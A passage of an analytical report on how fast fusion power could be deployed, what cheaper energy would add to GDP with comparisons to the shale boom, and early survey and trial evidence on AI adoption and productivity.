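The samples also leave out slow successes. A study published in 2018 could not include a technology invented in 1970 that becomes widespread in 2040 as a 70-year case. This makes the averages too short, even for technologies that will eventually spread. Carbon capture may turn out to be one of these slow successes. In 2016, Bento and Wilson thought it arguable whether carbon capture had even begun its formative phase, because nobody had yet sold industrial-scale systems year after year. By the same test, fusion has not begun its formative phase.

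Including failures might also change the lesson governments draw from the fast cases. Bento and Wilson warn that pushing a design to market before engineers have learned enough can cause it to fail. Their examples are the American breeder reactor and synthetic fuel programmes of the early 1980s, and German and Dutch attempts to move quickly to very large wind turbines. Denmark's commercial wind industry, by contrast, started with machines of 22 to 30 kilowatts. Because the samples contain only successes, they can show that wartime spending and public procurement sometimes shortened the wait, but not how often the same approach produced nothing.

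## How fast fusion power could be built

Most fusion projects plan to burn two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Their nuclei join to form helium and release energy at temperatures above about 100 million degrees Celsius. Fast neutrons carry off most of this energy, and in a power plant they would heat the surrounding walls to make steam. No solid container could hold fuel that hot, so engineers either confine it with magnetic fields, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak, or use lasers to crush a small pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it flies apart.

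### Four milestones

A predicted date for fusion power could refer to any of four milestones: fuel that releases more energy than the machine puts into it, a plant that makes more electricity than it uses, a pilot plant that supplies the grid, or a fleet of plants.

Scientists have achieved a net energy gain only from the fuel. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, got about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. Physicists call this ratio Q, so a Q above 1 means a net gain from the fuel. No other machine had achieved this by August 2026, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), an article for the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems. The facility's lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, roughly a hundred times what the fuel released.

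Producing net electricity requires a much higher Q. ITER, an experimental tokamak that the EU and six countries are building in southern France, should reach a Q of 10, producing 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating for about ten minutes at a time. ITER has no turbine, but a plant with the same figures that turned 35% of the combined 550 megawatts of heat into electricity would generate about 190 megawatts. If 40% of the electricity used for heating reached the fuel, heating would take 125 megawatts. The remaining 65 megawatts would have to run the magnets, refrigerators and pumps, and the owner could sell only what was left.

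### The state of fusion at the end of 2026

| Project | Goal | Earlier target | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC, United States | Q above 1 | 2025 | In final assembly in August |
| Polaris, United States | Net electricity | 2024 | Goal not reached |
| Orion, United States | Power to the grid | 2028 | Under construction, timetable uncertain |
| ARC, United States | Power to the grid | Early 2030s | Planned, target unchanged |
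| ITER, France | Q of 10 | Mid-2030s | Under construction, target now 2039 |
| STEP, Britain | Power to the grid | 2040 | In design, target unchanged |

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, is developing SPARC and ARC. It has raised $4 billion, about 30% of all the capital the fusion industry has attracted (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*). Its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said SPARC was about 80% complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). In August, the company expected to start operating SPARC within months. It will begin with low-power tests and work up to a Q above 1.

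ARC, the power plant Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to build in Virginia, should supply about 400 megawatts of electricity. Tyler August (2026), in *Less Than 10 Years?*, reports that the company has applied to connect it to the grid. In June, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics, which provide a check on the design but don't show that the plant will work.

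Helion, which built Polaris, is now building Orion in Washington state and has agreed to sell Orion's power to Microsoft. *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026) reports doubts about whether Helion can meet Microsoft's timetable.

On 2 December 2026 the European Commission published the EU's first fusion strategy. It calls for two test facilities by the early 2030s, one for magnetic fusion and one for laser fusion, according to World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026). The Commission will help design them and choose the sites, but interested member states would have to pay for them. It is also putting €77 million, which industry will match, into a partnership to develop components. The European Commission's *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition* (2026) announces a further €40 million for a fusion challenge.

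The EU's fusion strategy gives 2034 as the date for a complete set of policies to help companies build the first European power plants, not for a working plant. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟发布首份核聚变能源战略* (张 and 朱, 2026), the Commission wants to propose safety rules by 2030. The Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, welcomed the strategy but warned against publicly funded facilities that would compete with private developers.

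### Exponential growth, then linear growth

In *Economic aspects of the deployment of fusion energy*, Lopes Cardozo (2019) asks how fast fusion could spread if engineers had solved every technical problem and customers wanted every plant that industry could build. To answer this, Lopes Cardozo uses a model developed with Guido Lange and Gert Jan Kramer, based on Kramer and Haigh's earlier work on how energy sources grow. Its one constraint is that the industry's capacity to build plants must grow smoothly and never have to shrink.

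Fusion output would grow exponentially at first, from an average of about 100 megawatts to 100 gigawatts. That is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. Lopes Cardozo considers 2.5 to 3 years about the fastest doubling time that any energy technology has sustained. The exponential phase would take 25 years if output doubled every 2.5 years, and 60 years if it doubled every six. Fusion would then supply the equivalent of about 2.8% of world electricity demand in 2025.

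Growth then becomes linear, because power plants last so long. Suppose the world eventually wants 5,000 fusion plants and each lasts 50 years. Once the fleet was complete, owners would need only 100 new plants a year as replacements, so an industry that could build 250 a year would have to close more than half its factories. Cautious investors would stop adding factories once the industry could build 100 plants a year, and the rest of the fleet would take decades to build. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, the industry would reach that rate after building 300 to 400 plants, about 7% of the final number.

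Lopes Cardozo puts the linear phase at 30 to 50 years. The whole process would then take 55 to 75 years with fast doubling, and 90 to 110 with slow doubling. Smartphones don't face the same limit. Customers replace them every few years, so the factories needed to maintain the final stock are large enough to build it quickly.

The linear phase is the weaker half of the model. It depends on investors not building factories that will later stand idle, but a government in a hurry could decide to accept that waste. Solar power has also grown faster than the model suggested. It averaged about 317 gigawatts in 2025 and was still growing exponentially. A fit to data up to the early 2020s had shown signs that growth turned linear in about 2016, a trend that would have led average output to level off at 300 to 400 gigawatts.

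For fusion, the exponential phase matters more, at least for the next few decades. The model's estimates for that phase are optimistic because they assume working technology and unlimited demand.

### Five thousand plants in twenty years

In a 2012 energy-system study that Lopes Cardozo uses as an example, fusion grows from almost nothing in 2080 to between 4 and 5 terawatts of electricity in 2100. With one-gigawatt plants, that means building 5,000 in 20 years, or 250 a year. The world's nuclear fission industry could build about ten reactors a year when Lopes Cardozo was writing.

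Lopes Cardozo allows ten years from the start of construction to full power, including licensing and tests. At 250 plants a year, investors would have ordered 2,500 plants, costing tens of trillions of dollars, before the first one ran. If they paid in equal instalments during construction, they would have spent about half of that by then, still trillions of dollars on an unproven machine.

The industry would also need time to reach 250 plants a year. Growing from one plant a year would take eight doublings, or 20 years at the fastest rate. After 20 more years at full capacity, the fleet would be complete, and the industry would have two and a half times the capacity needed to replace retiring plants.

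The example is a good argument against that timetable, but not against fusion itself. The 2012 study looked for the best mix of energy sources under a limit on carbon dioxide. It found that a fusion fleet would be worth having by 2100, but it did not show how anyone would pay for the first plants.

### The valley of death

Engineers and investors use the term "valley of death" for the period when early plants need heavy investment and bring no return. Every new energy technology has to get through this period, but fusion's may be unusually expensive. Lopes Cardozo expects a first generation of about ten plants to cost hundreds of billions of euros. They would break down often, cost more than their competitors, and together produce about as much electricity as the world's wind turbines did in 2000. It cost orders of magnitude less to prove that other energy technologies worked.

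Fast growth makes the losses larger. Suppose each plant takes ten years of operation to earn back its cost, and the fleet doubles every 2.5 years. The industry then spends nearly three times as much on new plants as it earns from existing ones. If investors pay an average of five years before a plant starts running, the ratio rises to about eleven. With the same delay and a six-year doubling time, the ratio is about two, but the losses last decades longer. Even if every plant eventually makes a profit, the industry loses money for as long as it keeps growing at these rates.

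Europe's new funding of €77 million and €40 million comes to about a thousandth of €100 billion. Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised several times as much as the two sums combined in its latest funding round. Nexithon Technologies' *Europe's First Fusion Strategy Is a Funding Bet, Not a Physics Breakthrough* (2026) points out that the strategy itself describes a shortage of money for technologies between the laboratory and the market.

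Early customers could help fusion, as satellite operators helped solar cells. Microsoft may be one, through its agreement with Helion. But Lopes Cardozo doubts that fusion will attract buyers just by being clean and safe. By the time it is ready, most of its competitors should also be clean, so it will have to be cheaper or meet a need that they can't.

### Why long construction times prevent learning

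Manufacturers usually improve a product by selling one version, seeing what goes wrong and changing the next. This is very slow when each plant takes ten years to build. An industry that doubles every 2.5 years grows sixteenfold in ten years, so most of its plants would be under construction before anyone knew how well the design worked.

Suppose builders want to see each generation of plants run for two years before they order the next. The table shows how much larger each generation would have to be than the last to sustain a given growth rate.

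| Construction time | Time between generations | Increase needed to double every 2.5 years | Increase needed to double every 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5 years | 4 times | 1.8 times |
| 5 years | 7 years | 7 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 years | 12 years | 28 times | 4 times |

If each plant took ten years to build and fusion power grew fast, investors would have to follow ten plants with 280 of an improved design. If they ordered sooner, they would be repeating a design they had barely tested. Lopes Cardozo calls this technology lock-in. For example, if the demonstration plants use conventional superconducting magnets, the first commercial generation won't use newer ones. If that generation consists of tokamaks, the next one won't switch to stellarators, which confine the fuel in a twisted magnetic field. Similarly, a single generation of fission reactor designs dominated construction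 from about 1965 to 2000.

Developers can learn more from each generation by trying several designs at once. Suppose each design has a 30% chance of working, independently of the others. Trying five then gives an 83% chance of at least one success, and trying ten gives a 97% chance. If a working design is worth 30 times the cost of a trial, the best number to try is about seven. If each design has only a 15% chance of working, the best number is about ten.

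By this reasoning, the more than forty private fusion companies that existed by 2023 are less wasteful than they look. But their chances of success aren't independent. If there is a 50% chance that some shared problem defeats every design, no number of trials can raise the chance of success above 50%. Running trials in parallel also doesn't shorten construction, so later generations of reactors would face the same delay.

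### Three scenarios

Lopes Cardozo compares three scenarios. The first two follow Europe's official plan as it stood in 2019, in which three demonstration plants of about one gigawatt each reach full power by 2060 and run about 30% of the time. Fusion power then doubles every 2.5 years in one scenario and every six years in the other. The third scenario starts with a much smaller plant in 2030, averaging 50 megawatts, followed by fast doubling. The last row of the table adds a case that Lopes Cardozo doesn't consider, a small plant followed by slow doubling. The dates in the last column follow from the other columns.

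| Scenario | Average output at start | Doubling time | Doublings to 100 gigawatts | Year fusion reaches 100 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large plants in 2060, fast growth | 0.9 gigawatts | 2.5 years | 6.8 | 2077 |
| Large plants in 2060, slow growth | 0.9 gigawatts | 6 years | 6.8 | 2101 |
| Small plant in 2030, fast growth | 0.05 gigawatts | 2.5 years | 11 | 2057 |
| Small plant in 2030, slow growth | 0.05 gigawatts | 6 years | 11 | 2096 |

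Lopes Cardozo considers the first scenario unrealistic, because large plants take too long to build for fusion to double every 2.5 years. In the second, more plausible scenario, fusion makes no significant contribution until well into the twenty-second century. Starting with a small plant gives the best result, but only if fast growth follows. With slow growth, starting 30 years earlier brings fusion to 100 gigawatts only five years sooner, because a small plant needs four more doublings to get there. Lopes Cardozo thinks a small plant helps mainly by making fast growth more realistic, and less by allowing an early start.

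ARC would be larger than the small plant in the third scenario. If it started in 2033 and ran half the time, its average output would be 200 megawatts, and fusion output would have to double nine times to reach 100 gigawatts. It would reach that level in about 2055 with fast growth and 2087 with slow growth. A five-year delay to ARC would push both dates back by five years, while each extra year of doubling time would push them back by nine. The doubling time therefore matters more than the opening date of the first plant, although news coverage concentrates on the opening date.

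### How fast costs might fall

An industry's experience rate is the percentage by which its costs fall each time its total capacity doubles. For solar panels, the rate is 24%. Nexithon Technologies cites a study in *Nature Energy* that estimates fusion's rate at 2% to 8%, compared with the 8% to 20% assumed in earlier work. The fusion figures are all predictions, because nobody has ever sold a fusion plant.

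The difference becomes very large over the ten doublings of the exponential phase. If the first plants cost 100 per unit of capacity, plants built at the end of the phase would cost about 11 with an experience rate of 20%, 43 with 8%, and 82 with 2%. For fusion to become competitive by then, the first plants could cost at most about nine times the competitive price at the 20% rate, 2.3 times at 8%, and 1.2 times at 2%.

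Low experience rates would also make it harder for fusion to get through the "valley of death", the stage when a new technology is too expensive to compete without subsidies. Governments subsidised early solar panels because they reasonably expected prices to keep falling. An energy source whose costs fell by only 2% with each doubling of cumulative capacity might need subsidies indefinitely.

The low estimates are plausible for large plants built one at a time, given France's experience with fission. Fusion capacity might grow faster if factories produced small, identical reactors. ARC is smaller than the plants in Europe's official plan, but at 400 megawatts it is still a large construction project rather than a mass-produced item like a solar panel.

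### The companies' reply

Commonwealth Fusion Systems argues that new magnets have made the old timetables obsolete. The power a tokamak can produce per unit of volume rises with roughly the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field allows about sixteen times as much power. SPARC's magnets use high-temperature superconductors, which can produce a stronger field than conventional superconductors, so the machine can be much smaller than ITER.

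There is good evidence that the magnets work. A large prototype worked in 2021, and a second type of magnet passed its tests in 2024. According to Shankland, the company had tested 13 of the production magnets by August 2026 and found little variation between them. Lopes Cardozo wrote in 2019 that a much smaller machine would need an advance in physics, technology or design, and named these superconductors as a candidate, so the model is not an argument against SPARC. ARC's timetable is close to that of the third scenario, which Lopes Cardozo called the most optimistic.

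The company also has several ways to reach a Q above 1. It could run the magnets at their full 12.2 tesla with the fuel in a relatively calm state, or use a weaker field with the fuel at higher pressure. SPARC is designed for a Q above 10, so it could fall far short of that and still exceed 1.

AI is the other reason for optimism. In *Bob Mumgaard* (Haelle 2026), Mumgaard said that AI and other computing tools have given scientists better ways to model and analyse things, and that a single researcher can now analyse more data than whole institutions could ten years ago. He was talking about science in general, but fusion depends heavily on simulation and should benefit. Better models could shorten the design stage and help engineers learn more from each machine. They would do less to shorten construction, which limits growth in Lopes Cardozo's model. Commonwealth Fusion Systems began building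 SPARC's site in 2021 and was still assembling the machine five years later, even though SPARC doesn't need the turbines or much of the other equipment of a power plant.

### What physicists still doubt

Trabish reports that experts disagree about how soon fusion could be commercial. According to the company building SPARC, the physicists who reviewed its early plans expected it to pass a Q of 1 if the magnets worked. The later steps are more uncertain. Fast neutrons damage a reactor's walls, and nobody has yet exposed a full-scale wall to them for years. If operators often had to shut a plant down to replace damaged parts, it would produce much less electricity for the same investment.

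Tritium is another problem, because it decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly any exists in nature. A plant with one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 55 kilograms a year at full output, more than the world's civilian stock. Plants will have to make their own by surrounding the fuel with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Nobody has yet done this in a working fusion machine at close to the necessary scale.

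The supply of tritium could limit how fast a fleet of fusion plants grows, however much money investors have. Suppose each plant burns 50 kilograms of tritium a year and makes 5% more than it burns, and each new plant needs 10 kilograms to start. The surplus would let the fleet grow by at most 25% a year, doubling about every three years. If plants made only 2% more than they burned, the limit would be 10% a year and the fleet would take about seven years to double.

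## How much cheap energy would add to GDP

If engineers solved fusion's remaining problems and investors paid for a large fleet, the effect on GDP would depend mainly on how much cheaper electricity became. Economists usually start with a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a small improvement in one industry's productivity, it states:

*percentage gain in GDP ≈ the industry's sales as a share of GDP × percentage improvement in its productivity*

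*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example of the opposite case, a fall in productivity. If a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending becomes 10% less productive, GDP falls by about 2% in the long run, after workers have had time to move to where they are most useful.

The theorem works because firms buy electricity until one more unit is worth only what they pay for it, so the price measures how much another unit would add to output. The formula counts sales to businesses as well as households, so it includes the electricity used to make steel or run a hospital. *Macroeconomics as Explicitly Aggregated Microeconomics* (Baqaee, 2021) explains that other details of the supply chain don't matter for small changes, as long as markets are competitive.

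### Halving the cost of generation

The world generates roughly 32,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If generation costs an average of $70 per megawatt-hour, the total is about $2.2 trillion a year, or roughly 2% of world GDP. Halving that cost would save about 1% of GDP. Spread over 30 years, the saving would add about 0.03 percentage points a year to growth, which would then return to its previous rate. At its peak, steam added more than ten times as much to British labour productivity growth.

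Customers also pay for power lines, transformers and the companies that send the bills, and a new kind of power station doesn't make those cheaper. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) puts US electricity sales at about 4% of GDP. If generation makes up half of a typical bill, halving its cost cuts the bill by a quarter, which again saves about 1% of GDP.

Even this assumes that fusion supplies all the world's electricity at half the price people would otherwise have paid. If it supplied only a quarter at that price, the saving would be about 0.25% of GDP. If fusion only matched its competitors' prices, it would save nothing, although it might reduce pollution, most of which GDP doesn't measure.

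The formula leaves out the extra output that would likely come from people investing some of their added income in machines and buildings. In a standard growth model where capital earns a third of income, this investment raises the long-run gain from 1% to about 1.5%, or 0.05 percentage points of extra growth a year over 30 years.

### Large changes

Halving a cost is a large change, and Hulten's formula is accurate only for small ones. Baqaee and Farhi illustrate the error with the oil shocks of the 1970s, when they estimate that oil production fell 13% below its trend. Oil was 1.8% of world GDP in 1972, so the formula gives a loss of 0.23% of world GDP. But scarcity raised the price of oil so much that its share of world GDP reached 7.6% by 1979. Using the average of the two shares gives a loss of 0.61%, about 2.6 times as large.

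This is a good argument against using cost shares to estimate the damage from an energy shortage, but it doesn't show that the formula also underestimates the gains from abundant energy. When an essential input becomes cheap, its share of spending usually falls, so each further price cut matters less. Baqaee and Farhi found that this effect makes losses larger and gains smaller in their model of the US economy. They also estimate that US TFP would have grown by 87% between 1948 and 2014, instead of 68%, if industries with slow productivity growth had not come to make up more of the economy.

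The gain depends on how readily people use more electricity when it gets cheaper, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, users need a fixed amount of electricity for each unit of output. At one, they spend the same share of their money on electricity whatever its price. Above one, they spend a larger share as the price falls. The table shows the results of a simple model in which electricity generation starts at 2% of GDP.

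| Elasticity of substitution | GDP gain if the cost halves | GDP gain if the cost falls by 90% | Generation's share of GDP after a 90% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.65 | 1.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 18% | 17% |

The elasticities that Baqaee and Farhi use for the United States are all below one. With an elasticity of 0.65, even free electricity generation would raise GDP by only about 6%. The gain would be much larger only if people found so many new uses for electricity that they spent more of their income on it as it became cheaper.

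### Does energy matter more than its price suggests?

Some researchers think cost shares greatly understate energy's importance. Stern and Kander studied Sweden from 1800 to 2000 in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth* (2011). Over that period, the value of the energy Swedes used fell from about 90% of GDP to just over 10%. The early figure is high because it includes food, animal fodder and firewood, much of which households produced for themselves.

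Stern and Kander estimated that the elasticity of substitution between energy and the combination of labour and capital was 0.64 to 0.69. In their simulations of Swedish history, if energy use had stayed at its 1800 level, income per person in 2000 would have been 42% of its actual level. If Swedes had also never adopted better fuels or learned to get more output from each unit of energy, income would have fallen to a third of its 1800 level.

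These simulations show what Sweden would have lost without two centuries of progress in energy, but they don't measure how much a rich country would gain from cheaper electricity now. In Stern and Kander's model, energy limits growth severely when it is scarce and much less when it is abundant. In the late twentieth century, Swedish growth came mainly from technology that made labour more productive.

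The simulations also probably exaggerate the losses, because they assume that scarcity would not have changed saving, population growth or the pace of invention. Another odd result, which Stern and Kander acknowledge, is that the estimates imply technology made Swedish labour less productive before 1900.

Today's 2% may not be permanent. In their model, if the economy grew much faster than its energy supply, energy would take a rising share of spending, and a new source would be worth more than it is now. The gain from fusion would then come mostly from avoiding a shortage.

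In *Accounting for Growth*, Ayres and Warr (2002) go further and argue that energy has been a main driver of growth. They estimated how much "useful work" the US economy obtained from its energy, meaning the motion, heat and electricity left after losses in engines, furnaces and power stations. Using capital, labour and useful work as inputs, they could reproduce US growth from 1900 to the mid-1970s almost exactly, without a TFP remainder. The same inputs left about 12% of growth unexplained over the following quarter century. The method failed when they used raw energy instead of useful work.

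That failure suggests that technology is much of the explanation. Useful work rises when engineers build better engines and power stations, and the fuel needed to generate a kilowatt-hour fell by a factor of nine over the century. Ayres and Warr's measure of energy therefore includes part of what economists call TFP. This is a reasonable way to describe history, but it doesn't show that cheaper electricity alone would produce similar growth. They also acknowledge that energy use and output could rise together because growth increases the demand for energy.

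Ayres and Warr also object to cost shares on theoretical grounds. The usual proof that an input's share of income equals its contribution to output assumes that firms make everything in one step, but Ayres and Warr argue that each later stage of production multiplies energy's contribution. Hulten's theorem already allows for this, because it uses an industry's total sales and holds for supply chains of any length.

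BPE Institute's *Thermodynamics of Economic Growth* reports that 10% more energy raises output by about 0.5% in mainstream calculations, while Reiner Kümmel, Robert Ayres and others put the gain at 3% to 4%. In *Thermodynamic Laws, Economic Methods and the Productive Power of Energy*, Kümmel, Ayres and Dietmar Lindenberger reject the idea that energy's cost share of about 5% measures its productive power.

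If their figures were right, an extra dollar spent on energy would add six to eight dollars of output, so firms would buy much more energy unless something were stopping them. A shortage of suitable machines could be the obstacle, but then much of the gain would depend on building those machines.

The critics have a stronger case where markets fail. Emitting carbon dioxide into the atmosphere is generally free, so prices don't reflect the damage. Baqaee adds that when firms have monopoly power, a shock can move workers and capital to better or worse uses, which changes output in ways that sales shares don't capture. These effects could make the true gain larger or smaller than Hulten's formula implies.

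### New uses for cheap power

The best reason to expect more than a 1% gain is that people might use cheap electricity for things nobody does now. *Nuclear fusion is close enough to start dreaming* (Cowen, 2021) lists supersonic flights from Washington to Tokyo, desalinated water for deserts, outdoor heating and cooling, more robots and supercomputers, and machines that remove carbon dioxide and methane from the air. Fusion plants might also make hydrogen for planes that can't carry a reactor.

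This argument has some historical support. Ayres and Warr report that US electricity consumption grew more than 1,300-fold during the twentieth century, while the relative price of electricity fell by a factor of about ten. But that growth also depended on new inventions, higher incomes and the building of a national grid, which another price cut wouldn't repeat.

How much each new use would benefit depends on electricity's share of its cost. Desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours, which cost 25 cents at $70 per megawatt-hour, so halving the price of power would save about 12 cents. Griffiths, Pearson and colleagues cite an estimate of $0.53 to $1.94 per cubic metre for water from a fusion plant in *The commercialisation of fusion for the energy market*. A hectare of wheat in a desert might need 6,000 cubic metres a year, which would cost at least $3,180, more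 than the wheat would normally sell for. Cheap power could therefore help supply cities in dry regions long before it made farming in Nevada profitable.

Hydrogen is more promising. Making a kilogram by splitting water takes about 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs $3.50 at the same price, so halving the price of power would save $1.75. Cheap hydrogen could replace fossil fuels in industries that can't easily run on electricity. Griffiths and colleagues note that electricity met only about 20% of the world's energy demand in 2018, so its share could grow a lot. If cheap power eventually halved the cost of all energy, and energy made up 5% of all costs, the simple formula would give a gain of 2.5% of GDP.

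Nobody can list all the uses people will invent for cheap energy, so economists can't rule out Cowen's argument, but they could test it. If new uses were transforming the economy, spending on electricity would rise as a share of GDP while the price of electricity fell, as in the last row of the table above.

### What MIT's trillions measure

Discussions of fusion's economic value often include a much larger number. The World Economic Forum's *Is the world ready for the transformational power of fusion?* cites MIT research as showing that fusion could increase global GDP by $68 trillion to $175 trillion, but doesn't give the period or what the gain is measured against. The lower figure is more than half of the world's annual GDP, so a reader could easily take it for an enormous boost to growth.

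The figures come from *The Role of Fusion Energy in a Decarbonized Electricity System*, a 2024 MIT study by Armstrong, Field and colleagues. They are undiscounted totals for 2035 to 2100, in 2021 dollars. Discounting reduces the value of later gains because money available sooner can earn a return. At the study's discount rate of 6% a year, a trillion dollars in 2100 is worth about $12 billion in 2024.

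| | Base case | Cheaper plants |
|---|---|---|
| US construction cost per kilowatt in 2050 | $8,000 | $5,600 |
| US construction cost per kilowatt in 2100 | $4,300 | $3,000 |
| Fusion's share of world electricity in 2100 | 27% | 38% |
| Total gain in world GDP, 2035–2100, undiscounted | $68 trillion | $175 trillion |
| Same gain, discounted to 2024 | $3.6 trillion | $8.7 trillion |
| Gain as a share of world GDP over the period | 0.4% | 0.9% |

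The percentages in the last row are close to what Hulten's formula would give. They are averages, and because the gains grow over time, the gain in 2100 would be larger. But even if GDP in 2100 were 2.7% higher, three times the average in the cheaper case, fusion would have added only about 0.04 percentage points a year to growth since 2035.

The estimated value of fusion also depends on what it is compared with. Armstrong and colleagues compare two worlds that both cut emissions enough to limit warming to 1.5°C, one with fusion and one without. They assume that public opposition keeps nuclear fission from expanding in the countries that restrict it today, and that wind and solar become more expensive to use as their share of the grid grows. Fusion is valuable under these assumptions because the alternatives are expensive.

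The gain would be smaller with weaker climate policy. Griffiths and colleagues report that in the studies they reviewed, fusion captured no market without measures to limit climate change, because fossil fuels were cheaper. They cite one set of estimates of fusion's value, from zero to $30 trillion, with lower values if fission or carbon capture does well.

The MIT figures are also based on very fast construction. In the base case, fusion output grows from 2 terawatt-hours in 2035 to 375 in 2050, doubling about every two years, faster than even in Lopes Cardozo's fast-growth scenarios. Spitzer, Pelzer and colleagues (2025) used a model of Europe's energy system to estimate the cost of a delay. With plants below $4,000 per kilowatt, fusion saved nearly €2 trillion by 2100, discounted to 2020. Starting in 2050 instead of 2035 cut those savings by more than half.

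Most of the European savings came from building less storage and fewer wind and solar farms, since fusion plants could run when the weather was poor. Fusion also reduced the need for long-distance transmission by up to 20%, so a steady power source can save some money on the grid even though it doesn't make the wires cheaper.

### The American shale boom

The United States has already been through one large, fast change in energy supply, the growth of shale gas. Drillers had used pressurised fluid to fracture rock commercially since 1949, and in 1981 the Texas company Mitchell Energy began trying to extract gas from shale. Its engineers found a cheap, water-based method in the late 1990s, which drillers soon combined with horizontal wells. Shale supplied about 1% of US natural gas in 2000, more than 20% in 2010 and about half in 2015. It reached a fifth of supply about 12 years after Mitchell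 found the successful method, 29 years after the company's first attempts and 61 years after the first commercial fracturing.

The economists Catherine Hausman and Ryan Kellogg estimated in 2015 that the shale gas boom had cut the price of US gas by almost half by 2013. Buyers gained $74 billion a year (0.44% of US GDP) and producers lost $26 billion, for a net gain of $48 billion (about 0.3% of GDP) before counting environmental damage. US gas was worth about 1% of GDP at the well before the boom, so halving its price should have saved buyers about 0.5% of GDP, which is close to the 0.44% estimate.

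Shale oil had a larger effect. Mine Yücel and Michael Plante of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated in 2019 that it raised US GDP by about 1% between 2010 and 2015, roughly a tenth of growth in those years. James Feyrer, Erin Mansur and Bruce Sacerdote estimated in 2017 that new oil and gas production created as many as 640,000 jobs and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.4 percentage points during the Great Recession. Their estimate depends on the assumption that the boom took no workers from other industries, which is more plausible in a recession than in normal times.

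Shale oil's contribution to GDP growth works out at about 0.2 percentage points a year for five years, several times the estimate for halving the cost of electricity over three decades. Much of the difference arises because crews could drill a shale well in weeks and send its output through existing pipelines and refineries, while a fusion plant would take years to build. The United States also gained by replacing imported oil with its own, which the world as a whole can't do.

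## What AI has done to productivity and GDP so far

Like the shale drillers, AI developers could reach customers through existing infrastructure. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that gave the public easy access to generative AI, which produces text, computer code and images on request. Four years later, there are enough data to look for an effect on output, at least in the United States.

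Building AI and using it can both raise GDP. A data centre, like a power station, adds to GDP during construction, even if nobody finds a good use for its chips. Using AI raises GDP only if people do more or better work with it.

### Who uses AI, and how much

Estimates of AI use in American business at the end of 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys from the same few weeks. About 18% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. About 41% of workers told the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey, that they used generative AI for their jobs. The figure from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of businesses was about 78%.

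All three can be right because they count different things, as Brown (2026) argues in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally. The Atlanta survey weights firms by their number of employees, so one AI project at a large firm counts its whole staff toward adoption. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 10 employees each and 10 firms with 1,000 each. Only the large firms use AI, and 4,500 of their employees use it. The adoption rate is then 10% of firms, 41% of workers, or 92% if firms are weighted by number of employees.

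Surveys of AI use also differ in which firms they sample. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues contrast the Census Bureau's estimate that 17% of firms used AI in March 2026 with the 88% in a McKinsey survey from November 2025. The Census survey has a representative sample of 200,000 firms, very few of them large. McKinsey surveyed whoever it could easily reach, including many large corporations.

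Estimates of AI use also depend on how the survey question is worded. In late 2025, half of American workers told Gallup that they had used AI at work, but only 13% used it daily. Just 21% told the Pew Research Center that they did at least some of their work with it. Barr (2026) notes in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that some workers may use AI without telling their managers, so managers may not know how much their own firms use it.

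The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming worded their questions for the Real-Time Population Survey to resemble older government surveys about computers and the internet. By August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI at work or at home. About 20% used a personal computer three years after the IBM PC launched in 1981, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. AI's lead was smaller at work, where by 2024 it had spread about as fast as the personal computer had.

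The same adoption rate may represent much less use for AI than for computers in 1984, because a firm that bought a computer had spent thousands of dollars and presumably had a job for it, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but for most of those tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them use AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that more than two thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

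### Trials on particular tasks

Researchers have found clear productivity gains when they measure a single kind of work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Inexperienced agents gained the most. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work slipped a little.

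Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined randomised trials of an AI coding assistant at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with 4,867 software developers in total. Developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be between 6% and 46%.

The research group METR got the opposite result in early 2025. It gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

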